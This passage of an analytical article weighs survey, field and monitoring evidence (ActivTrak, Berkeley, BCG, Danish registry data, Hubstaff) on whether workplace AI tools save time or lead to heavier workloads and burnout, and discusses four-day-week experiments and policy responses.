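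Disengagement risk also depends on how much of a job is done on a computer, which may be why it was highest in education. A teacher who spends five hours in front of a class has little time left to log productive hours, even if the lessons are absorbing. ActivTrak describes people in the at-risk group as "chronically under-challenged", but its software cannot distinguish boredom from work away from the screen.

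People who gained free time from AI could end up in the same group. Suppose an employee with 6 hours 15 minutes of productive time a day saves 43 minutes of it on email, as the regular Copilot users did, and goes home early. Her productive time falls to 5 hours 32 minutes, just below the lower limit for a seven-hour goal. If this lasts for most of the year, ActivTrak will list her as at risk of disengagement, even though she has gained the free time that optimists promised.

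### Freed capacity that AI did not free

ActivTrak found no evidence that AI frees capacity, yet warned that the capacity freed by the fall in overload turns into disengagement. Both statements can be true if something other than AI freed the capacity, such as companies hiring more staff or sharing work more evenly. But then the rise in disengagement would not be evidence about AI. If AI did free the capacity, the first statement is wrong, and so is the claim that AI gives nobody any time back.

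Relief from overload is also unlikely to have led to disengagement. An employee with a seven-hour goal would have to lose nearly three hours of productive time on most days to move from the overload risk group to the disengagement risk group. Someone who went from nine hours to seven and a half would have a healthy day.

The people who stopped being overloaded are therefore probably not the same people who became underused. ActivTrak could check this by following individuals from one year to the next, but it has published only the size of each group.

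### What shorter focus time may mean

Of the measures in ActivTrak's data, focus time seems closest to how work feels. AI users lost 23 minutes of it a day, which journalists took as a sign of strain. ActivTrak suggests a more benign possibility, that AI is "absorbing the cognitive load that focus time used to carry".

AI could reduce focus time even though people spend only a few minutes a day in AI tools. An analyst who used to spend half an hour reading a 40-page report might ask for a summary and read it in five minutes. She would lose 25 minutes of focus time but might be no worse off if the summary was accurate.

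The loss could also come from how the software classifies time. ActivTrak may count a writer as multitasking when she switches between a draft and a chatbot, even if she is thinking about the same paragraph throughout. Or AI users may really be more distracted, because they have more messages to answer or more tasks open at once.

ActivTrak's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a later Gallup survey offers some evidence. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, but that most had noticed no change in mental effort. More of them should have found work easier if AI had taken over much of the work that required concentration, or harder if constant switching had worn them out.

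Most of these users also reported no change in collaboration. That is much closer to the 5% rise in collaboration time that ActivTrak found after people adopted AI than to the 145% rise in chat.

### The Berkeley field study

The first of the two studies that journalists cited on burnout followed people at work. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months at an American technology company with about 200 employees. She and Aruna Ranganathan described the results in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026, while the research was still in progress.

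In an interview with Counts, Ye said that the researchers had begun without a hypothesis about whether AI increased or reduced work. She was regularly on site, attended meetings and watched how people moved between tasks and tools. The researchers also followed internal channels such as Slack, according to Tom's Hardware. They conducted more than 40 interviews, which would cover about a fifth of the company if they interviewed each person once. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists engineering, product, design, research and operations among the departments, and notes that employees did more work even when nobody required them to use AI.

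Ye described changes in when and how people worked, as well as in the number of tasks. People sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they were using AI in moments that had been breaks. They also worked on several things at once, for example by running AI in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

People spoke of momentum and of being able to do more while they were using AI, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some described feeling busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. This difference may help explain why surveys disagree, since someone may rate a tool highly after an hour with it and still be worn out by the end of the month.

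The study gives good evidence of how AI can make work more tiring. Ye saw people skip their breaks, so she did not have to rely on employees' memories or guess from application logs. But she and Ranganathan studied a single technology company with broad access to AI, and did not compare its employees with similar ones who lacked access. A product launch or a demanding new manager during those eight months could have had some of the same effects.

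The study is also weaker evidence of burnout than some of the coverage implied. Rogelberg wrote that the heavier workload "led to more burnout" and reduced efficiency in the long run. Ye's own account is that constant switching and too little recovery "can" impair judgment and increase errors over time. Quiroz-Gutierrez likewise reports that the researchers warned of burnout, which is different from counting people who have burned out. Eight months is also a short time to observe long-run effects.

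### Boston Consulting Group and "AI brain fry"

The second study is larger but relies on self-reports. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. The team, from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers. Search Engine Journal reports that the survey took place in January 2026, that the respondents worked at large companies and that 41% of them were leaders.

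According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the respondents who used AI said they had experienced this kind of fatigue. The question was whether they had ever experienced it, so the figure includes people who felt it once as well as those who felt it every day. Some described a "buzzing" or a mental fog that forced them to step away from the computer.

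Rogelberg reports that people whose work with AI required close oversight, such as reading and interpreting text it had written, put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People who used up to three AI tools said their productivity had improved, but self-rated productivity dropped sharply among those who used four or more. Going by these answers, heavy use of AI could bring more strain without more output, which would contradict the trap argument's claim that both rise together.

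The rates by occupation also suggest that brain fry depends on more than how much people use AI. ITPro reports rates of 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources and 18% in software development, but about 9% among managers and leaders. Yet in Gallup's survey, leaders used AI most frequently, with 51% using it often, compared with 26% of employees without management duties. The surveys define these groups differently, but leaders may find AI less tiring because they have less of its output to check line by line.

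BCG surveyed people only once, so its results do not show whether AI use or exhaustion came first. A marketing manager with too many campaigns may turn to five AI tools because she is already exhausted. Companies may also give the most AI to the people with the hardest jobs. Julie Bedard, one of the researchers, told Axios that the team started the study because they saw the problem in people regarded as high performers. Those people may have had heavy workloads before AI arrived.

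People who reported brain fry were also more likely to intend to quit (34%, compared with 25% of the others). Even if every respondent used AI, the 34% represents only about 70 people, so the nine-point gap is imprecise. The gap could also arise because people who dislike their jobs are more likely to report any kind of fatigue.

BCG has a commercial interest in the subject, since it advises companies on introducing AI. Bedard's remedies, redesigning roles and training staff, are the kind of help consultancies sell. But she did not exaggerate the result. According to Search Engine Journal, she called it an early warning, not a reason to stop using AI. The survey also partly backs her advice, because brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support.

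### Evidence of lower stress

In BCG's survey, Bedard and colleagues also found lower burnout scores among people who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks, although their mental fatigue was no lower. The two can differ because burnout builds up over months, while fatigue may pass after a night's sleep. An administrator who no longer copies figures between spreadsheets may like her job more but still be tired after an afternoon of checking what the AI copied.

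This makes it hard to generalize about AI's effect on stress. In the survey, people who oversaw several tools or agents were at greatest risk, whereas most AI users in ActivTrak's data spent less than 1% of their hours in AI tools. BCG's warning may apply to more people as companies introduce agents, but it poorly describes the workforce in ActivTrak's data.

ActivTrak found that AI users had 9% more days of healthy utilisation than non-users. This is ambiguous evidence of relief from overwork, because a day can count as unhealthy for being too short as well as too long. In the July data, AI users had more productive time than non-users, so some of their extra healthy days may be ones that would otherwise have been too short.

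The Copilot trial provides firmer evidence because a lottery decided who got access. Ye saw work spread into the evening at a company where employees used AI for all kinds of tasks. In the trial, regular users of a tool built into their inbox spent about 50 minutes less a week on email outside normal hours.

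## Where the saved time goes

The last premise of the trap argument is Gabriela Mauch's claim that the capacity AI frees up "immediately gets repurposed into doing other work". This is true only if AI saves people time and they spend that time working. ActivTrak does not measure saved time, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where most AI users in a large survey put their saved time into other tasks. But they saved only about an hour a week, and their recorded hours stayed the same.

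### Saved time and free time

Saved time is time a task no longer takes because AI helped with it. It becomes free time only if the worker works fewer hours. A paralegal who used to spend three hours on a contract and now spends two has saved an hour, which could go to any of six places.

| Use of the saved hour | Example | Does she get free time? | Her productive time in ActivTrak's data |
|---|---|---|---|
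| More output | She starts on another contract | No | Unchanged |
| Better quality | She rereads the contract for loopholes | No | Unchanged |
| Checking AI's work | She looks up the cases the chatbot cited | No | Unchanged |
| Rest | She takes a longer lunch and leaves at the usual time | A break, but not a shorter day | An hour less |
| Fewer hours | She goes home an hour early | Yes | An hour less |
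| Fewer staff | Her firm lets one of its eight paralegals go | No | Unchanged, if she keeps her job |

The firm in the last row can manage with seven paralegals instead of eight because eight people who each save an hour of an eight-hour day together save one person's full day of work.

ActivTrak would record the same productive time in four of the six cases. Mauch's phrase "other work" could cover most of those four, but an employer would care whether the paralegal was drafting more contracts or correcting a chatbot's mistakes.

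Time spent checking AI's work should be subtracted from the time it saves. If the paralegal needs the whole hour to look up the chatbot's cases, AI has saved her no time. People may forget to subtract checking time when they estimate how much time AI saves them.

### How much time people save

Estimates of the time saved vary widely. The London School of Economics (LSE) and the consulting firm Protiviti surveyed nearly 3,000 workers and 240 executives worldwide. According to LSE's *AI boosts productivity by the equivalent of one workday per week* (2025), professionals who used AI saved an average of 7.5 hours a week. Those trained in AI saved 11 hours, compared with 5 for those without training.

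LSE valued the average saving of 7.5 hours a week at about £14,000 a year for each employee. That figure assumes people spend the saved time working, but the announcement gives no breakdown of how they used it. In GoTo's 2026 survey, employees saved more than two hours a day, or over ten hours a week.

The Danish estimate is far lower. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Statistics Denmark to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. In an earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they estimated that users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or 67 minutes in a 40-hour week. That is about a seventh of LSE's figure.

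Some of the gap may be due to timing, because LSE published its results a year after the Danish survey and AI tools had improved by then. But the Danish sample is much larger, and the researchers checked against official records that it represented the occupations they were studying. Research centres at the University of Chicago funded the Danish study. Protiviti advises companies on introducing AI, and GoTo sells workplace software.

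### What people do with the time

Of the Danish AI users, 85% said they had moved their saved time to other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the same tasks that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. The shares add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently give more than one answer. Someone who spent most of her saved time on a new project and a little on extra breaks would be counted in both groups.

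Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how both changed for AI users and comparable non-users after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The differences were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% by December 2024. The researchers found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity.

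Two per cent of a 40-hour week is 48 minutes. If AI users had taken all the time AI saved them as time off, their hours would have fallen by about 2.8%, and the study should have detected that. It should also have detected an increase of several hours a week, like the one Jiang and colleagues found in exposed American occupations. The smallest gap in ActivTrak's October comparison was 48 minutes a day.

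However, official records may miss unpaid evening work, and for some salaried staff they may only repeat the hours in the contract. The study is therefore better evidence that AI left official hours unchanged than that nobody worked late. It also covers chatbots in 2023 and 2024, before most people had AI agents.

Results differed in the October 2026 Hubstaff poll of American computer-based workers. EconoTimes reports that 39% said they finished work earlier thanks to the time AI saved, 26% said they spent it on additional tasks and 15% said little had changed. If "finished work earlier" means going home earlier, more people gained free time than took on extra tasks, which counts against Mauch's claim. But the phrase could also mean that they finished one task sooner and then started another.

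Hubstaff's *AI Is Saving Employees Time* (2026) takes a pessimistic view of its results. It describes the saved time as "not turning into either relief for employees or added output", although the people who finished earlier were the largest group. Hubstaff's chief executive, Jared Brown, said that AI was giving time back to employees but that most organisations "aren't capturing it as capacity". On that view, the free time of an employee who leaves at four is capacity that her employer failed to capture.

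The headset maker Jabra drew the opposite conclusion from its survey of more than 6,000 knowledge workers. Tilo (2026), in *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds*, quotes Jabra's report as saying that the time AI creates is "being reinvested" in more decisions, responsibilities and collaboration. Over the previous year, 85% of respondents had taken on more of at least one type of work, while only 35% said that any part of their work had shrunk, so at least half saw some part grow and none shrink.

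That supports the premise about rising workload better than the premise about saved time, because a person's work can grow over a year for reasons unrelated to AI. Jabra also sells equipment for calls, so it stands to gain from the finding that work now involves more meetings and collaboration.

### How saved time turns into more work

Some of the saved time goes to extra tasks that workers take on themselves. A marketing manager who used to send a designer a rough brief can now make a web banner herself with AI. It takes her 20 minutes and saves the designer an hour, so the company gains, but she has an extra task. If the banner isn't quite good enough, the designer still has to tidy it up. Employees in the Berkeley study took on this kind of work without being asked. Newport quotes Ranganathan's explanation that AI makes additional tasks "feel easy and accessible".

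In Denmark, only a minority of AI users had taken on new work by late 2024. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users reported new workloads and 8% had new tasks. Where employers promoted them, about 18% of users had new tasks. Much of this work existed only because of AI. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking its output or complying with rules about its use, and another 26% involved fitting chatbots into the workplace. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

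Managers can also use up the saved time by raising targets. Schawbel (2026), in *How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum*, describes a project that used to take three weeks and now takes one. The manager then plans the next project for one week. A colleague who doesn't use AI gets the same deadline and starts using it to keep up. Both end up with no spare time and learn to keep quiet about the next shortcut they find.

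Surveys suggest that employers commonly expect more of workers who use AI. In the Hubstaff poll, 46% of AI users said their employer expected more of them after they started using AI, and only 5% said it expected less. Business Quarter's *AI workloads intensify pressure across hybrid workplaces* (2026) reports that 57% of workers in Britain surveyed by Owl Labs, which makes cameras for meeting rooms, said AI had increased expectations of their output.

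But a higher target doesn't always use up all the time saved. If AI halves the time an analyst needs for each report and her manager raises the target from four reports to six, she still finishes in three-quarters of the time she used to need. Some of the people in the Hubstaff poll could have had more to do and still finished earlier.

Faster writing creates a different problem, because it saves the author time but takes up other people's. When AI cuts the time to write a memo from an hour to ten minutes, an author writes memos she would once have considered too unimportant, and each recipient still has to read them. Some also need fixing. In the Hubstaff poll, 53% of AI users said that at least once a month they received AI-assisted work that needed substantial correction, and 45% spent an hour or more a week reviewing or fixing it. In GoTo's survey, 77% said that AI-generated work took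 longer to review than human work, and 43% of employees admitted using AI content they suspected was poor.

The Donut reported that ActivTrak had found that faster drafting led people to send more emails. ActivTrak does not count emails, so it could not have found this, and the Copilot trial found no such rise in replies.

Competition between companies is the hardest of these pressures for a single employer to resist. Suppose two agencies each spend 100 hours on an advertising campaign, and an AI tool cuts the work to 80. One agency gives its staff the 20 hours off at full pay, so its costs stay the same. The other uses the 20 hours to serve more clients and cuts its price by up to a fifth. The first agency then has to lower its price or lose business. Schawbel cites the view of Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG, that companies cannot afford to pay the same wages for fewer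 hours and cannot pass the cost on to customers. Jiang and colleagues' results for highly competitive industries fit this view.

A company can also use the saved time to employ fewer people. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) reports that firms strongly prefer layoffs, which please investors. But by the end of 2024, the number of employees had not changed any differently at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not.

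### An illustration with ten people

AI can save everyone in an office time and still leave them with a longer day. In a hypothetical office of ten people, AI saves each person 30 minutes a day, which they use to write one extra document. Six colleagues spend five minutes each reading it. The writing uses up the saved time, and the reading adds an average of 30 minutes to each person's day.

The ten documents take 300 minutes to read in total (10 × 6 × 5), or 30 minutes a person. Each person has saved 30 minutes, spent them writing and taken on another 30 minutes of reading, so the workday is half an hour longer than it was before AI.

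| Change in minutes per person per day | Saved by AI | Extra writing | Extra reading | Length of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes an extra document | −30 | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| One person stops writing (her own day) | −30 | 0 | +30 | 0 |
| Everyone stops writing | −30 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Everyone writes, but each document takes 10 minutes | −30 | +10 | +30 | +10 |
| The same, with two readers instead of six | −30 | +10 | +10 | −10 |

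The person who stops writing gets her half hour back, but the other nine still send her as much to read as before, so she ends up with the working day she had before AI. Her colleagues each have about three minutes less to read, which they may not notice.

The result depends heavily on the number of readers. If a document takes 10 minutes to write, the office breaks even at four readers. AI can also shorten the reading. If everyone skims a one-minute summary of each document, six documents would take six minutes instead of 30.

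The extra documents may also be worth having. If each one saved its readers a ten-minute conversation, everyone would spend half an hour reading but an hour less talking, so the day would be half an hour shorter than before AI.

### Email and washing machines

Newport thinks something like this happened with email. Email was much easier than faxing or leaving a voicemail, so people should have spent less time communicating. Instead, they began messaging back and forth all day, which felt productive but, in his view, hurt almost every other part of their jobs. He suspects people are now doing the same with small tasks, trading ideas with chatbots and producing drafts that are often too sloppy to use.

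The parallel with email shows how making messages easier to send can lead to more of them. It is weaker as a forecast, because email didn't help anyone read messages, whereas AI can help with both sending and reading. Time spent on email fell in the Copilot trial, while in Newport's account email increased the time office workers spent on messages.

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan described a similar disappointment with household technology. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and modern stoves made individual chores much lighter, but American housewives still spent about as much time on housework as before. Families began washing clothes at home instead of sending them to laundresses and commercial laundries. They also changed their clothes more often and expected cleaner rooms. Gas stoves saved men and children from chopping and carrying wood, but women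 still had to do the cooking.

A marketing manager who uses AI to make her own banners is in much the same position as a housewife who has a washing machine and no longer sends her laundry out. The machine made the task easy enough for her to do herself, so it became part of her work.

The comparison has limits, however. A housewife had no manager to set her targets and no rivals to undercut her, and nobody could lay her off when the washing machine arrived. Cowan's pattern lasted for decades, but women's housework fell substantially in the later twentieth century as more women took paid jobs.

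### When it is a trap and when it is a choice

Extra work is a trap if people would rather have the time but cannot take it on their own. All ten people in the illustration would be better off if nobody wrote the extra documents. But the first to stop only gets her old day back, and at her next appraisal she will have produced less than her nine colleagues. That could matter a good deal. *AI has cut daily working time* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 83% of the British directors and senior managers in one survey said speed of output had become more important in evaluating employees.

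Spending the saved time on more work is a choice if people prefer what the extra work brings. A freelance translator who charges by the page and doubles her speed can halve her hours or nearly double her income, and many would choose the extra income.

Salaried employees seldom get that offer. In the 2025 version of their study, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. For someone who earns $50,000 a year and saves 2.8% of her hours, that is about $40 to $100 a year. Recorded hours did not fall either, so it is hard to argue that these workers chose higher pay over free time when they got very little of either. Some may have been happy with the exchange anyway, because AI users also reported better and more creative work, and spending an hour on something interesting instead of filing is a gain even if the day is just as long.

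People's stated preferences are also more mixed than either story suggests. In a 2018 survey led by Schawbel, workers said how many days a week they would choose to work if their pay stayed the same. Four days was the most popular answer, at 34%, but 28% chose five, and only 4% wanted to stop working altogether.

People who have had a shorter week seem to value it highly. After a six-month trial of a four-day week at 33 businesses, 42% of the workers said they would need a pay rise of 26% to 50% to go back to five days, and 13% said no amount of money would be enough. Even a 26% rise is more than the 25% that a fifth day would add at the same daily rate. But the businesses had volunteered for the trial, and workers elsewhere might value the extra day off less.

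Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate economist who studies automation, also treats the outcome as open. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying of AI's productivity gains, "We could move to a four-day week easily". He was describing what the gains would allow, and companies that compete on price may still decide against a four-day week.

### Managers who say their day is shorter

Some managers do say that AI has given them time back. In April 2026 Nielsen surveyed 1,701 directors and senior managers in seven countries for monday.com, which sells work-management software. Ingham reports that 43% of the 350 British respondents said AI had cut their daily working time, compared with 40% in the United States, 38% in Australia and 29% in France. Business Quarter's *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (2026) adds that the respondents all worked for organisations with at least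 500 employees, and that the figures are their own assessments, with no independent record of their hours.

The headline of Cawley's *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (TechRadar, 2 December 2026) also says that most ordinary workers disagree. Nielsen's survey could not have shown that, because it included only leaders, and most of them did not report a shorter day either. Among American leaders, 40% did, which is close to the 39% of AI users in the Hubstaff poll who finished work earlier. The two questions differ, but on these numbers the gap between bosses and staff may be smaller than the headline implies.

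Managers do have advantages. They can often decide when to go home, and they spend much of their time on work that AI handles well. Of the British leaders, 60% said AI had reduced their administrative work, such as status updates and emails.

But 44% were spending more time and effort reviewing and guiding their team's output, as one would expect if AI helped their staff produce more. And 55% said that finding and testing worthwhile uses for AI took more effort than it saved. That 55% could be almost entirely different people from the 43% with shorter days, so AI may be saving some managers time while creating more work for others than it saves.

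### Companies that shortened the week

A few companies have deliberately turned saved time into free time. In June 2025 Roger Kirkness, the chief executive of the software company Convictional, moved his 12 employees to a 32-hour week without cutting their pay. Axios reports that he did so because of AI, although he said AI speeds up writing code but not everything else. One of his engineers said he was amazed at how much faster he could work.

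In an account he wrote for Convictional, Kirkness gave his goal as "to maximize the productivity of the team", and he expected output to go up. He reasoned that creativity and judgment matter more once AI handles routine work, and that people need rest for both. He also thought that employees would adopt AI faster if they trusted the company to share the benefits.

The company's rule for Fridays set it apart. Kirkness banned internal meetings, operational work and internal messages on that day, leaving only customer support, which employees take turns to provide. The ban means that nobody has to read a colleague's memo on a Friday. If a company only told its staff to go home when they had finished, they could still send each other extra documents to read.

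The free day still depends on the company maintaining its productivity and meeting its clients' needs, according to Convictional's written policy, *Four Day Workweek* (2025). Kirkness set out his reasons and expectations at the start, so his account is evidence of how a company can protect free time, but not of how well the arrangement worked.

Some other employers also said that AI saved them enough time to start or keep a four-day week, according to *Washington Post* reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Could AI Bring Us Four-Day Workweeks?* (2026). At Peak PEO, a London company that helps businesses employ people abroad, job openings that used to attract two applications attracted 350 after the move to a four-day week. Hiring benefits like this can offset some of the pressure to compete on price, at least while most rivals still work five days.

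Brick Media, a social media agency in Florida, shows that AI isn't necessary for a shorter workweek. *A CEO gave his employees Fridays off* (Lin, 2026) describes how the agency moved to four nine-hour days in 2023 at full pay. It gives each social media manager at most seven clients and hires more people when its managers approach that limit. Revenue grew by about 160% in three years, but profit margins stayed roughly the same because payroll grew too. The limit means that managers who work faster aren't given more clients, and the owner gives up the higher margin that a heavier workload might have produced.

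Safeguard Global also tried a four-day week, but the workload did not shrink to match. Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) reports that some employees worked longer days from Monday to Thursday to get their Fridays off, which led to burnout, while others secretly worked on Fridays. The chief executive dropped the mandate.

The economist and sociologist Juliet Schor, who has studied four-day-week trials for years, says that successful companies first cut low-value activities. In an interview with the software company SAP, she put the average productivity gain at about 13%, with virtually no increase in work intensity at most companies. If she means output per hour, a company could produce in a little over 35 hours what used to take 40. Producing the same amount in 32 hours would require a gain of 25%.

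AI could make up the difference if it saved the 7.5 hours a week that LSE's respondents reported, which would cut a 40-hour week to 32.5 hours. The Danish saving would leave it at almost 39 hours.

### Who decides

Workers can decide how to use the time they save as long as their employer doesn't notice. Someone who works at home and finishes at four can spend the last hour in the garden, but that is harder if her employer monitors her computer. A software developer who commented on Newport's article wrote that AI had cut some of his week-long tasks to an hour, and that he could produce the same amount in less time. He still worked roughly the same hours because his employer expected it.

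Such expectations are older than ChatGPT. In Schawbel's 2018 survey of 3,000 employees in eight countries, 45% believed they could easily finish their work in five hours a day if nobody interrupted them. Yet many were working more than 40 hours a week, partly to keep up appearances. If people already had hours to spare and stayed at work, they are unlikely to leave earlier because a tool saves them another hour.

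Employers have more power to change this, because they set the targets, the calendar and the rules for promotion. Ben Barnett of monday.com told Ingham that employers "must think carefully about how the working day is used" now that AI saves time. An employer can free all ten people in the illustration at once by limiting the number of documents. But it can usually take back what it grants, as Safeguard Global did. An employer acting alone also still has to compete with companies that keep the longer week.

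A union agreement is harder to withdraw, and it covers colleagues as a group, so nobody has to be the first to stop. If it covers a whole industry, it binds competitors too. Unions in some countries are already campaigning for shorter hours, although not necessarily because of AI. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that Mexican unions marched for a 40-hour limit that May, and that the Irish Congress of Trade Unions debated a four-day week in July. It also suggests that AI could raise productivity enough to make shorter weeks normal.

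A law would also cover employers without unions. In 2024, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a 32-hour work week, and he has since argued that workers whose productivity rises because of AI should get shorter hours instead of losing their jobs. Axios described the bill as unlikely to get far in Congress. Even if it passed, it would not apply to companies abroad that compete with American ones.

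In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, an advocate of the four-day week attributes the five-day week to roughly a century of lobbying between manufacturers and their employees.
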